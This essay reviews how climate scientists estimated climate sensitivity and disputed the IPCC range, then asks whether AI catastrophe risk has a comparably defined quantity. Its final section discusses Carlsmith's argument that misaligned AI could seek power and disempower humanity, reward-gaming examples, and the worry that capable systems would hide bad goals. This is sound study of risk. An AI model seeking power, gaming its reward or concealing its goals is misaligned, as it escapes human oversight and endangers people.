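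A range can stay the same because scientists are anchored to it or because they lack the evidence to improve it, so stability alone does not establish anchoring. Anchored scientists would keep the limits even when new evidence pointed elsewhere, whereas scientists who merely lacked good evidence would move them once they had some. Estimates made by a fixed procedure, without a committee to choose the limits, provide a second test. If the official range reflected the evidence, these estimates should be about as wide.

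The record after 2001 counts against anchoring, because the IPCC moved the lower limit when the evidence changed. It raised the limit as evidence against low values accumulated, then lowered it back to 1.5°C when studies of measured warming pointed the other way. The IPCC states these limits to the nearest half degree, so the limit could return to exactly 1.5°C even if the underlying estimate had shifted by one or two tenths. Rounding may also explain some of the earlier stability.

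The results of the second test are harder to interpret. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a public review draft from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), describes a calculation by Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger. They ran a simple climate model 80,000 times and compared it with temperatures since 1856, allowing for different forcings and natural variability. Their 90 per cent interval was 1.0 to 9.2°C. The CCSP draft treats the contrast with the IPCC range as a sign that experts underestimate uncertainty. But a 90 per cent interval should be wider than a "likely" one, and this calculation used only the temperature record, while the IPCC could also draw on other evidence.

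Later evidence also gives defenders of the range some support. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues used several lines of evidence to put effective sensitivity at 2.6 to 3.9°C, according to Carbon Brief's *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out*. That estimate lies entirely inside the old range, but the support is limited because even an arbitrary range three degrees wide could have contained it by chance. Nor does the estimate contradict van der Sluijs and colleagues, whose argument was about why the range stayed the same and did not depend on its being wrong.

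Anchoring therefore seems a fair explanation for part of the stability up to 2001, especially at the low end, but a poor one for the ranges in AR4 and AR5. It may have affected the reports' readers for longer. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) warned that the IPCC's numerical estimates fixed policymakers' attention on the expected outcome, and that agreed statements could leave out or play down the extremes.

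### Experts questioned one at a time

Questioning a committee's members individually is one way to see what the committee leaves out. In this method, called expert elicitation, an interviewer asks each scientist for a full probability distribution and doesn't try to bring them to agreement. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers the results a useful addition to other evidence.

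The CCSP draft describes how interviewers try to limit peer pressure and anchoring. They usually publish the experts' names but don't link them to particular answers. They ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the middle one, then suggest a slightly more extreme value and ask how it could occur. If the experts can think of a way, the interviewers invite them to extend the limit. This makes it harder for experts to recite a familiar range, although they still know it.

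Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate scientists for a study they published in 1995. Nearly all of them gave broad distributions that overlapped with the IPCC range. One disagreed completely, giving an average of about 0.3°C with very little uncertainty. An elicitation reports that answer alongside the others, whereas a committee would probably have outvoted the scientist or recorded the view as a minority opinion. The CCSP draft advises against averaging such answers together, because the outlier could be right.

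Fifteen years later, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, using three scenarios of future forcing. All 14 ranked clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperature, but they disagreed about the other sources and about the warming itself. Even for a moderate rise in forcing by 2050, their middle estimates of the warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8°C, and some experts' central ranges did not overlap.

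Ten of the 14 experts gave more than a 17 per cent chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C. Zickfeld and colleagues chose 17 per cent because "likely" leaves up to a third of the probability outside the range, and half of that is about a sixth. By this standard, most of the experts thought high values more likely than the IPCC's wording implied. But the IPCC never said that the remaining third was split evenly. An expert who put 30 per cent above 4.5°C and almost nothing below 2°C could have accepted the AR4 range without contradiction. The interviews show that the range hid differences about high sensitivity, but not that anyone had endorsed a range they disbelieved.

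Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, put similar questions to 29 scientists. Their answers resembled those from 2010, and both groups gave substantially higher values than the 16 scientists questioned in 1995. The IPCC kept its upper limit at 4.5°C over the same period. The three studies questioned small groups chosen in different ways, so some of the rise may come from who took part. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists simply repeated a number they had learned.

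Millner and colleagues also tested whether the experts trusted their own probabilities. Each scientist first named a value that they thought climate sensitivity had an even chance of exceeding. They then chose between a bet that it would exceed that value and a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls. Anyone who really believed the probability was one half should have no preference between the two bets. The researchers set up similar bets for each expert's high and low values.

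Five of the 29 scientists made choices that no single set of probabilities could explain. These included three of the nine who, in a separate task, had preferred an urn with known contents to one with unknown contents, and two of the other 20. Millner and colleagues conclude that some experts have doubts that a probability doesn't capture and the standard interview misses. The evidence is weak because the sample is so small. It was strongest for bets on the high end of the range, where the IPCC was also least sure of its limit.

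Most of the scientists Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed expected another 20 years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

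## From 2020: combining the evidence, and the disputes over the result

Ten years after those interviews, Sherwood and 24 colleagues published a likely range less than half as wide as the IPCC's. They had begun the work in 2015 at a workshop in Ringberg Castle, Germany. They estimated a 66 per cent probability that effective sensitivity was between 2.6 and 3.9°C and a 90 per cent probability that it was between 2.3 and 4.7°C, with a median of 3.1°C. Almost all of the narrowing came from raising the lower limit.

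They used three lines of evidence. For the process evidence, they added up the individual feedbacks, using theory, satellite observations and detailed simulations of clouds. For the historical evidence, they compared the warming since the nineteenth century with the forcing that caused it. For the evidence from past climates, they made a similar comparison for the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and for the mid-Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago.

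In AR5, estimates of climate sensitivity based on measured warming had been lower than those based on other evidence. Part of the gap turned out to be due to the pattern effect, which means that feedbacks depend on where the surface warms. Since about 1980, the western tropical Pacific has warmed while parts of the eastern Pacific have cooled, which has increased the low cloud that reflects sunlight. Climate models project that the eastern Pacific will eventually warm strongly too. If it does, the low cloud will shrink, and a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause more warming than the record so far implies.

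### Priors and likelihoods

Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence with Bayes's rule, which they illustrate with a thermometer. Suppose a thermometer with a typical error of 2°C reads 1.5°C in fresh water. The water is liquid, so its temperature must be between 0 and 100°C. If there is no reason to favour any value in that range, the prior, meaning what someone believes before taking the reading, is a flat distribution over it. The likelihood is the probability of reading 1.5°C at each possible true temperature. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is what the person should believe afterwards. The posterior gives no probability to temperatures below zero, so its average is 2.27°C, higher than the reading.

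For climate sensitivity, the calculation is approximately:

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(historical warming | λ) × p(past climates | λ)

The first term is the probability of each value of the feedback parameter λ, given a prior and what scientists know about the individual feedbacks. The other two are likelihoods, which measure how well each value of λ would explain the warming since the nineteenth century and the temperatures of the distant past. Because the terms are multiplied, a value of λ that any one of them makes very improbable stays improbable, however well it fits the other evidence.

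The lines of evidence also don't have to give the same range. If one line showed that sensitivity was above 3°C and another that it was between 0 and 4°C, together they would place it between 3 and 4°C. Different ranges would mean that somebody had made a mistake only if they didn't overlap.

The choice of prior is harder than in the thermometer example. Sherwood and colleagues divided λ into six feedbacks and treated every value of each, from −10 to 10 watts per square metre per degree, as equally probable at the start. But a flat prior on λ isn't flat on sensitivity. With a forcing of 4 watts, λ from 1 to 1.5 corresponds to sensitivities of 2.7 to 4°C, while λ from 0.5 to 1 corresponds to 4 to 8°C. The two intervals have the same prior probability, although the second covers a much wider range of sensitivities. Some researchers therefore prefer a prior that treats all values of sensitivity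 as equally probable.

The team also tried a prior that was flat on sensitivity up to 20°C. The 66 per cent range rose to 2.8 to 4.5°C and the 90 per cent range to 2.4 to 5.7°C. They thought this prior was difficult to defend because using it means assuming in advance that the feedbacks tend to cancel. Someone who adopted it and then learned more about melting ice would have to revise their view of clouds without any new evidence about clouds. That is a good reason to prefer the original prior. But the choice of prior moves the top of the 90 per cent range by 1°C, so the evidence against high sensitivity is still too weak to make that choice irrelevant.

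### Three lines or one line three times

The multiplication is valid only if the lines of evidence are independent, meaning that an error in one gives no reason to expect an error in another. An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on independence.

Suppose a scientist starts with odds of 1 to 4 that sensitivity is below 2°C, which is a 20 per cent chance. Three lines of evidence then each favour higher values by 4 to 1. If they are independent, each one divides the odds by four:

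- 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/256, or a probability of about 0.4 per cent

If all three rest on the same data and the same assumptions, they amount to one line counted three times, and the scientist may divide the odds by four only once:

- 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or a probability of about 6 per cent

A scientist who wrongly treated the three studies as independent would understate the chance of a low sensitivity by a factor of 15. All three studies would agree whether or not they were independent. To learn whether they were independent, the scientist would have to find out how each study could be wrong.

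The same applies to the thermometer. A second reading of 1.5°C from an infrared sensor would reduce the typical error from 2 to 1.4°C. Reading the same thermometer again would probably repeat the same error and so add nothing. To judge how much a reading from another thermometer made in the same factory would help, the person would need to know why the factory's thermometers go wrong.

### Looking for shared errors

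Sherwood and colleagues therefore went through the errors that could affect more than one line of evidence. Some would push two estimates in opposite directions. For example, if carbon dioxide's forcing were larger than scientists think, the historical estimate would fall and the estimate from past climates would rise, so combining them would cancel part of the error. The team ignored most of these errors, and doing so, if anything, made their range too wide. They concentrated on errors that would push two estimates in the same direction.

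Climate models were an obvious reason the three lines of evidence might not be independent, because the team used them to interpret all three. Modelers know how much the planet has warmed, and they may have discarded models that failed to match the record or chosen a cooling effect from pollution that made their models fit. In that case, feedbacks taken from the models would partly repeat the historical evidence. To address this, the team supported the main feedbacks with satellite observations and with detailed simulations that play no part in climate projections. They also estimated the effect of pollution particles from evidence about the particles themselves, without using the temperature record.

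They found one error that could make both the process and historical estimates too high. Both assume that the uneven warming of the Pacific is temporary. If carbon dioxide is causing part of it in a way that models miss, the eastern Pacific may never catch up, in which case the true sensitivity is lower than either estimate.

To see how much this mattered, the team assumed that half of the variance in their correction for the pattern effect was common to both lines. From those two lines alone, the 90 per cent range was 2.2 to 6.9°C if they were independent and 2.1 to 7.4°C with the shared error. The difference is small because each line has much larger errors of its own, which in the historical estimate had six times the variance of the shared error. But the figure of one half is a judgement, and the shared error would matter more if other uncertainties shrank.

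The calculation covers only problems that somebody had already thought of. For unknown problems, Sherwood and colleagues argue that only clouds seem able to produce a feedback large enough to overturn the result. A cloud feedback that strong should also have shown up in the historical record or in past climates, unless a second, unrelated surprise hid it. This argument is reasonable, and it depends on the three lines of evidence measuring the response of the same physical system.

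### Taking evidence away

The team repeated the calculation with different parts of the evidence removed and with other assumptions changed, so readers who distrust one line of evidence can see the result without it.

| Calculation | Median | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines (baseline) | 3.1°C | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without process evidence | 3.1°C | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
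| Without historical warming | 2.9°C | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without the mid-Pliocene | 3.1°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–5.1°C |
| Without the ice age | 3.2°C | 2.6–4.1°C | 2.3–5.1°C |
| Without any past climates | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| Prior flat on sensitivity | 3.5°C | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| Prior flat on sensitivity, without process evidence | 3.7°C | 2.8–5.2°C | 2.3–6.9°C |
| More room for extreme errors | 3.1°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–4.9°C |

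The historical record contributes most to ruling out low values of climate sensitivity. Without it, the bottom of the 66 per cent range falls from 2.6 to 2.3°C. For high values, the most important evidence comes from past climates. The ice age and the mid-Pliocene can each partly make up for the absence of the other, so removing either raises the top of the 90 per cent range to 5.1°C, but removing both raises it to 6.4°C.

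From these runs, Sherwood and colleagues concluded that reasonable changes in assumptions would keep the 66 per cent range within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 90 per cent range within 2.0 to 5.7°C. They reached these limits by removing the historical record, the ice age and the mid-Pliocene one at a time, and by changing the prior. They excluded the runs without process evidence because they thought accepting them would mean throwing out much of the physics of climate. The limits also exclude the run without any past climates, so 6.4°C is a more suitable upper figure than 5.7°C for anyone who distrusts all reconstructions of ancient temperatures.

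The old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C looks better supported after this exercise than it did in 2013, when the IPCC gave it a probability of at least 66 per cent. Its probability is 93 per cent in the baseline calculation and at least 82 per cent in the alternatives that the team considered plausible. Nearly all of the remaining probability is for values above 4.5°C, at 7 per cent in the baseline and up to 18 per cent in the alternatives.

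### What would have to be wrong

The team also set out the argument without probabilities, by asking which mistakes would have to be true together for sensitivity to lie outside the old range. A value of 1.5°C or less would need an error in every line:

- Low clouds would have to reduce warming, contrary to satellite observations and detailed simulations, or some other cloud type would have to produce a strong cooling effect that nobody has predicted.
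- Pollution particles would have to have caused almost no cooling since the nineteenth century, or the oceans would have to go on warming much more unevenly than expected.
- The mid-Pliocene would have to have been cooler, and the ice age warmer, than the range scientists infer from the evidence, or sensitivity would have to vary with the climate far more than expected.

A sensitivity above 4.5°C would also require several errors, but smaller ones. Clouds would have to amplify warming more than observations suggest. Pollution would have to have hidden close to the largest plausible amount of warming, or the pattern effect would have to be unusually strong. Ice-age ice sheets and dust would have to have cooled the planet much less than scientists think, or feedbacks would have to have been much weaker in the cold.

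This version helps readers who find the statistics hard to follow. A critic can take one item, argue that it is more probable than the team believes, and see which others would still have to be true. The list also shows that the upper limit is weaker, because most of the conditions for a high sensitivity only require quantities to be at the far end of their accepted ranges, whereas for a low sensitivity the measurements would have to be wrong in several places.

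### The IPCC's combined estimate

The IPCC's own assessment, published the following year, counted emergent constraints as a fourth line of evidence. To find one, researchers look across many climate models for a relationship between sensitivity and something observable, such as the warming since the 1970s. They then use the observed value to work out which sensitivities are plausible. Sherwood and colleagues had left this method out of their baseline because they weren't sure it was independent of the other lines. When they added it as a test, the 66 per cent range rose by only 0.1°C.

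Forster and colleagues summarise the four lines as follows.

| Line of evidence | Central value | Likely | Very likely | Extremely likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4°C | 2.5–5.1°C | 2.1–7.7°C | – |
| Warming over the instrumental record | 2.5–3.5°C | above 2.2°C | above 1.8°C | above 1.6°C |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4°C | below 4.5°C | above 1.5°C | below 8°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | – | 1.5–5.0°C | – |
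| Combined assessment | 3°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C | – |

The IPCC explains that a one-sided limit is twice as likely to be wrong as either end of a two-sided range with the same stated likelihood. "Very likely above 1.8°C" allows up to a 10 per cent chance of a lower value, whereas the 2.1°C at the bottom of the process range allows only about 5 per cent. "Likely below 4.5°C" allows up to a one in three chance that sensitivity is higher.

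Read this way, the table contains little direct support for an upper limit of 5°C. The process evidence extends to 7.7°C, the instrumental record gives no upper limit, and evidence from past climates excludes only values above 8°C with much confidence. Emergent constraints give an upper limit of 5°C, but the method is new and reuses information from the other lines of evidence. Forster and colleagues adopted 5°C with only medium confidence, partly because Sherwood's team had obtained a similar figure without emergent constraints.

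They did not run a new Bayesian calculation to combine the rows. They reasoned from the same principle, that several independent lines against a value count for more than one, and rounded to the nearest half degree. For the very likely range, they found broad support for a lower limit of 2°C. The likely range came from a simpler step. Information about it was partly missing or one-sided, so they placed each limit about halfway between the best estimate and the very likely limit:

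- lower limit: halfway between 3 and 2 is 2.5°C
- upper limit: halfway between 3 and 5 is 4°C

The most widely quoted result in the chapter is therefore partly an interpolation. This is little cause for concern, because the result almost matches the detailed calculation by Sherwood's team, which put the likely range for ECS at 2.6 to 4.1°C. The agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent confirmation, because the chapter relied on the team's review and four of the chapter's twelve main authors had helped to write that review.

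Forster and colleagues considered widening the combined range further to allow for unknown errors. They decided against it because they had already added uncertainty to the individual lines of evidence and thought it unlikely that all of them were biased in the same direction. This reasoning again assumes that the lines are independent, and much of the confidence in the final range depends on that assumption.

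### Models that ran too hot

Until 2001, the IPCC based its range mainly on the sensitivities of climate models. In 2021 it left those figures out of the calculation. The spread between models had recently widened, which made them harder to use for this purpose. Modelling centres run a common set of experiments every few years. In the round that informed AR5, the sensitivities ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C, and in the next round, which informed AR6, they ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C.

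Some of the hottest models were better in other ways. Their builders had corrected how the models simulated clouds outside the tropics that contain both ice and liquid water, so that the clouds matched satellite observations more closely. The correction also increased the warming that those clouds caused. This made the models' sensitivity less plausible, probably because the earlier error had been offsetting another one.

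The IPCC left out the models' own sensitivities mainly because including them as a separate line of evidence would have counted some information twice. Scientists already use models to estimate several feedbacks, the forcing in past climates and the size of the pattern effect.

A collection of models is also not a random sample of possible Earths. Modelling centres share computer code, so models come in families and can share mistakes. Builders may also adjust or abandon a model that gives a strange result before anyone else sees it. Models had improved over decades, but their sensitivities had not moved closer together, mainly because of low clouds.

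Forster and colleagues thought it would be circular to reject a model just because its sensitivity was outside their range, so they compared the models with past climates instead. Models with high and low sensitivity could both match the measured warming since 1850, because strong cooling from pollution often offset the extra warming in the sensitive ones. The period since the 1970s was a better test because the cooling from pollution changed less. Over those decades, models with a sensitivity above 5°C generally warmed more than the real world. The few of them that had simulated the ice age, the mid-Pliocene and an even older warm period also failed to match the temperatures that scientists have reconstructed.

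Even these comparisons have a weakness. In one American model, applying the usual energy-budget method to the simulated warming since the nineteenth century would have given a sensitivity of 1.8°C, although the model's actual value was 5.0°C, because the pattern effect made the sensitivity look lower. Earth could also have a high sensitivity and have warmed just as mildly so far, which is why the hot models were not ruled out.

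The IPCC projected future warming using simple models adjusted to fit the assessed range. Carbon Brief still recommends keeping the hot models for studies of risk, because the evidence can't rule out their sensitivities. This is sensible, because a planner who wants to know how a 5°C sensitivity would affect rainfall needs a detailed simulation of it, even if such a value is unlikely.

### The case for a lower value

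Scientists have long disputed estimates of climate sensitivity. In 1900 Knut Ångström objected that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the heat it could, and scientists took half a century to establish why he was wrong. In 2007 Stephen Schwartz estimated a sensitivity of 1.1°C from short-term variations in temperature, and other researchers disputed his method. Forster and colleagues judge that these debates deepened scientists' understanding and strengthened the agreement. The most detailed challenge to the new range came a year after they wrote.

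It came from Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher who had published low estimates for years. Estimates of this kind usually start from the energy budget since the nineteenth century. With the IPCC's 2021 figures, forcing had risen by 2.20 watts per square metre, the planet was gaining 0.59 watts more than before, and the surface had warmed by 1.03°C:

ECS = 3.93 × 1.03 / (2.20 − 0.59) ≈ 2.5°C

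A similar calculation around the time of AR5 had given 2.0°C. The estimate rose because researchers had revised upwards both the measured warming and the forcing from carbon dioxide, and had concluded that pollution was hiding more of the warming. The 2.5°C estimate does not account for the pattern effect. The IPCC authors obtained a median of 3.5°C and a 90 per cent range of 1.7 to 13.8°C with a correction based on observed sea temperatures, and a median of 2.7°C and a range of 1.7 to 5.9°C with a smaller correction from simulations. The correction hardly changes the lower limit, but the median and the upper limit depend heavily on it.

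In *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022), Lewis reworked the Sherwood team's entire calculation. He kept their equations, replaced their prior with one derived from a mathematical rule, and corrected what he considered an error in how they computed the likelihoods. He then replaced many of the input values with ones he thought more recent or better justified. His median estimate was 2.16°C, with a 66 per cent range of 1.75 to 2.7°C and a 90 per cent range of 1.55 to 3.2°C.

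Most of the drop came from the new inputs rather than the new statistics. The dispute is therefore mainly about evidence, such as how large the pattern effect has been. Lewis has some support on that point in the IPCC chapter, which cites a study he wrote with Thorsten Mauritsen, one of the chapter's authors. The study found a smaller pattern effect in two models when the models used a different record of sea temperatures. The chapter accepts that the true effect could be smaller than in its main example.

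But a smaller pattern effect alone wouldn't lower the estimate to 2.16°C. Sherwood's team removed the historical record and still got a median of 2.9°C, the lowest in any of their runs. Lewis had to lower the values implied by several lines of evidence. He may be right about some of these changes, but his result depends on most of his choices being right. His range is also much narrower than the Sherwood team's, even though those choices are disputed.

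Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest reviewed the work since the IPCC report in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (2024). They concluded that the published probabilities were still roughly valid, and that later studies claiming a narrower range had left out important uncertainties, such as missing processes and imperfect relationships between the evidence and sensitivity. This is a stronger reply to Lewis's claim to precision than to his individual choices of data, which researchers have to settle one by one.

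### The case for a higher value

James Hansen, whose model had supplied the top of Charney's range, came to think that the IPCC's estimate was much too low. In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), he and his colleagues compared the last ice age with the warmer period that followed. They treated the change in greenhouse gases and ice sheets as the forcing, and used recent temperature reconstructions, which show a colder ice age than many earlier reconstructions did. They estimated a sensitivity of 4.8°C, with a 95 per cent range of 3.6 to 6.0°C.

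A colder ice age implies a higher sensitivity if nothing else changes. In 2020, Sherwood's team allowed for a cooling of 3 to 7°C. A year later, the IPCC considered 5 to 7°C very likely. But the sensitivity estimate also depends on what caused the cooling. Sherwood and colleagues found that even with 7°C of cooling, a sensitivity of 6°C would require the ice sheets to have had less than half the effect that most studies estimate. If the ice sheets reflected more sunlight than Hansen's team assumed, they caused more of the cooling and carbon dioxide caused less.

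*Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), by Vincent Cooper and colleagues, gave a further reason for caution. Sherwood's team had not corrected past climates for the pattern effect because they lacked reliable maps of ancient temperatures. Cooper's team used new reconstructions that combine chemical and biological traces of past temperatures with climate models. The large northern ice sheets concentrated cooling outside the tropics, where feedbacks amplify it strongly. The ice-age climate therefore responded more to its forcing than today's climate would to carbon dioxide alone.

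With this correction, evidence from the ice age alone gave a median estimate of 2.4°C. Combined with the other lines of evidence, it gave a best estimate of 2.9°C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.4 to 3.5°C and a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.1°C. If the correction holds, it strengthens the upper limit of the IPCC's range, which is the weakest part, and undermines Hansen's method, because a cold ice age would no longer imply an equally high modern sensitivity. But the correction depends on a small number of reconstructions and on how well atmospheric models respond to them, so other groups will need to reproduce it with different reconstructions and models.

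Hansen and his colleagues added a second argument in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025). Satellites show that the Earth has reflected less sunlight since the start of the century. Cuts in air pollution caused part of this change, including cuts in sulphur from ships under a 2020 rule. Hansen's team argued that cleaner air and melting ice could explain only some of the darkening, and attributed much of the rest to clouds responding to the warming. That would mean a strong cloud feedback. They put sensitivity at 4.5°C, give or take half a degree.

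Their estimate of the shipping rule's effect, about 0.5 watts per square metre, is well above most others, which are nearer 0.1 or 0.2. A smaller effect from shipping would leave even more of the darkening to explain, so this disagreement does not refute the case for a strong cloud feedback. The short record is a harder problem, because two decades of cloud changes mix the response to warming with natural variation and with pollution changes elsewhere. The pattern effect also shows that cloud behaviour can last for decades and still be temporary.

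### The energy imbalance

The same satellite record is also evidence against low estimates. The planet's energy imbalance grew from 2001 to 2023. Over those years the Earth absorbed more sunlight and also sent more heat to space. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (2025), Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared these two trends with simulations and found that models with low sensitivity, especially below 2.5°C, failed to reproduce them.

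Lewis's median of 2.16°C falls in the range where the models did worst. That doesn't refute it, because a model can have a low sensitivity for many reasons, and a different low-sensitivity model might fit the trends. The objection to Hansen about short records also applies here. Forster and colleagues had earlier warned that the satellite record might be too short for reliable estimates of feedbacks. The "may" in the title is justified, but this is evidence against low values that doesn't depend on the nineteenth-century temperature record or on ancient climates.

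The IPCC's range remains the official estimate, and the IPCC has not yet published the assessment that will replace it. The central estimates of Lewis, Cooper and Hansen run from 2.16 to 4.8°C, all within the very likely range of 2 to 5°C, but only Cooper's is within the likely range. Lewis's 66 per cent range ends almost a degree below the start of Hansen's 2023 range, so the two cannot both be right. But Lewis, Cooper and Hansen each give a number for the same quantity, show which measurements it depends on, and accept that better measurements of clouds, pollution or the ice age could prove it wrong.

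## Whether AI catastrophe has a defined quantity and a governing law

Lewis, Cooper and Hansen can disagree about a single number because they are all estimating the warming from the same change, a doubling of carbon dioxide. They don't have to predict how much coal people will burn. Charney's group set that question aside in 1979, and later researchers could do the same.

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how AI systems behave, but also on who builds them, which laws apply and how people respond to early accidents. Suppose two forecasters agree that deploying a certain kind of system widely would carry a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. One thinks companies are 90 per cent likely to deploy it. The other expects governments to step in and puts the chance of deployment at 10 per cent. If nothing else could cause a catastrophe, their overall probabilities are 18 and 2 per cent,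 even though they agree about how dangerous the system is.

A forecast of AI catastrophe can also change the outcome. If a high estimate alarms governments enough to act, the probability of catastrophe falls. Publishing an estimate of climate sensitivity does not change climate sensitivity.

### A conditional quantity

Forecasters could follow Charney and estimate only how AI systems would behave under stated conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith partly did this by dividing one argument for catastrophe into steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists Carlsmith's six claims about the period up to 2070. In these claims, a system is "aligned" if its goals are roughly those people want it to have.

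- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered.
- That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

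In Carlsmith's version, each claim is conditional on the ones before it, so a forecaster can estimate them one at a time and multiply the results. This separates some of the politics from the technology, because the incentives to build such systems depend on markets and governments, while a misaligned system's tendency to seek power depends mostly on the system. That tendency could be expressed as a quantity a little like ECS, namely the chance that a system with a given ability and training seeks power against its instructions.

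Ability and training are the easier parts to state. Researchers can score a system's ability on a set of tests, although two systems with the same score may be good at different things. Developers know how they trained a system, even if they publish little about it.

"Power" is harder to define. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost. Every agent then has a reason to want power, but what counts as power differs from agent to agent, and one agent can gain it without anyone else losing it. Others define power as having more options. An agent may not want more options, because they take longer to consider. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much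 power they give.

The definition also has to specify how much power a system must seek to qualify as power-seeking. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, and very few people want to rule the world. A system that requests more computing time than its task needs is seeking power only in the mildest sense.

Finally, a probability must refer to a set of cases. "Five per cent" could mean that a system seeks power in one task out of twenty, in which case its developers would probably notice quickly. It could also mean that one training run in twenty produces a system that seeks power whenever it expects to succeed, and testing the systems from the other nineteen runs would not reveal it.

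A definition is still possible. Climate scientists also had to decide which responses counted, and they excluded the melting of the great ice sheets. A committee could specify the tests, the training method, the opportunities a system gets and the level of power-seeking that matters. For one system, the resulting number could be almost as well defined as ECS.

That number would be hard to apply to the next system, because no law connects one system to another. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so decisions about burning fuel affect the climate through one quantity, the concentration in the air. AI risk depends on many kinds of decisions, including what data developers train on, what behaviour they reward, what tools they give a system and how closely they watch it. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the nearest thing AI has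 to a carbon dioxide concentration, and the field's best-established regularities are about it.

### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a text, and its prediction error measures how far its predictions fall short on average. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such relations scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

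error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Hoffmann's team tested the formula's implications with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments:

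- model term: 406 / (70 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.08
- data term: 411 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.16
- total: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling both takes roughly four times the compute and lowers the predicted error from 1.94 to 1.89.

Hoffmann's formula resembles Arrhenius's finding that each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming. Both let a researcher predict the effect of a large increase from smaller ones. But physicists can calculate carbon dioxide's forcing from how the gas absorbs radiation, which they measure in a laboratory without reference to the climate. The constants in Hoffmann's formula come from fitting a curve to the same kind of result that the formula predicts. Fits like this are also open to revision. Kaplan's team had advised developers to enlarge models much faster than their training data, and two years later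 Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat Hoffmann's formula as the basic model of training. The formula covers only the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes they want, and Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for this stage remain largely unpublished. This gap matters for assessing risk because developers use the later stages of training to shape how a model behaves.

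### Where the measured relations stop

Prediction error harms nobody, so a theory of catastrophe would have to connect compute to ability, ability to behaviour, and behaviour to harm.

| Step | What connects the two | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to prediction error | A formula fitted to hundreds of training runs | Measured, for the first stage of training |
| Compute to ability | A roughly steady gain in test scores for each doubling | Measured across models, on an artificial scale |
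| Ability to behaviour | Examples of faulty goals, and theorems about ideal agents | No agreed formula, and the direction is disputed |
| Behaviour to harm | Arguments about deployment, oversight and response | No formula, and human choices enter directly |

The figures for ability come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time compute doubles, or about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. This relation has been close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, but a point has no fixed meaning outside the index. Cunningham and colleagues also separate the "narrow" abilities that help with AI research from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and think the narrow ones could improve much faster, which a single score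 would hide.

Researchers have measured the chain as far as ability, but not from ability to behaviour. They have examples of how training can produce the wrong goal. In one that Thorstad describes, designers rewarded an agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. These examples show that such failures happen in simple systems, but they don't provide a rate that researchers could extrapolate.

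Thorstad expects these failures to become less likely as systems train on broader data, because a capable language model will have learned that nobody wants keys for their own sake. Other researchers fear that greater capability will increase the risk, because a more capable system with bad goals would be better at hiding them. They therefore disagree about whether capability raises or lowers the risk, whereas Charney's group already knew that water vapour amplifies warming and disagreed only about how much.

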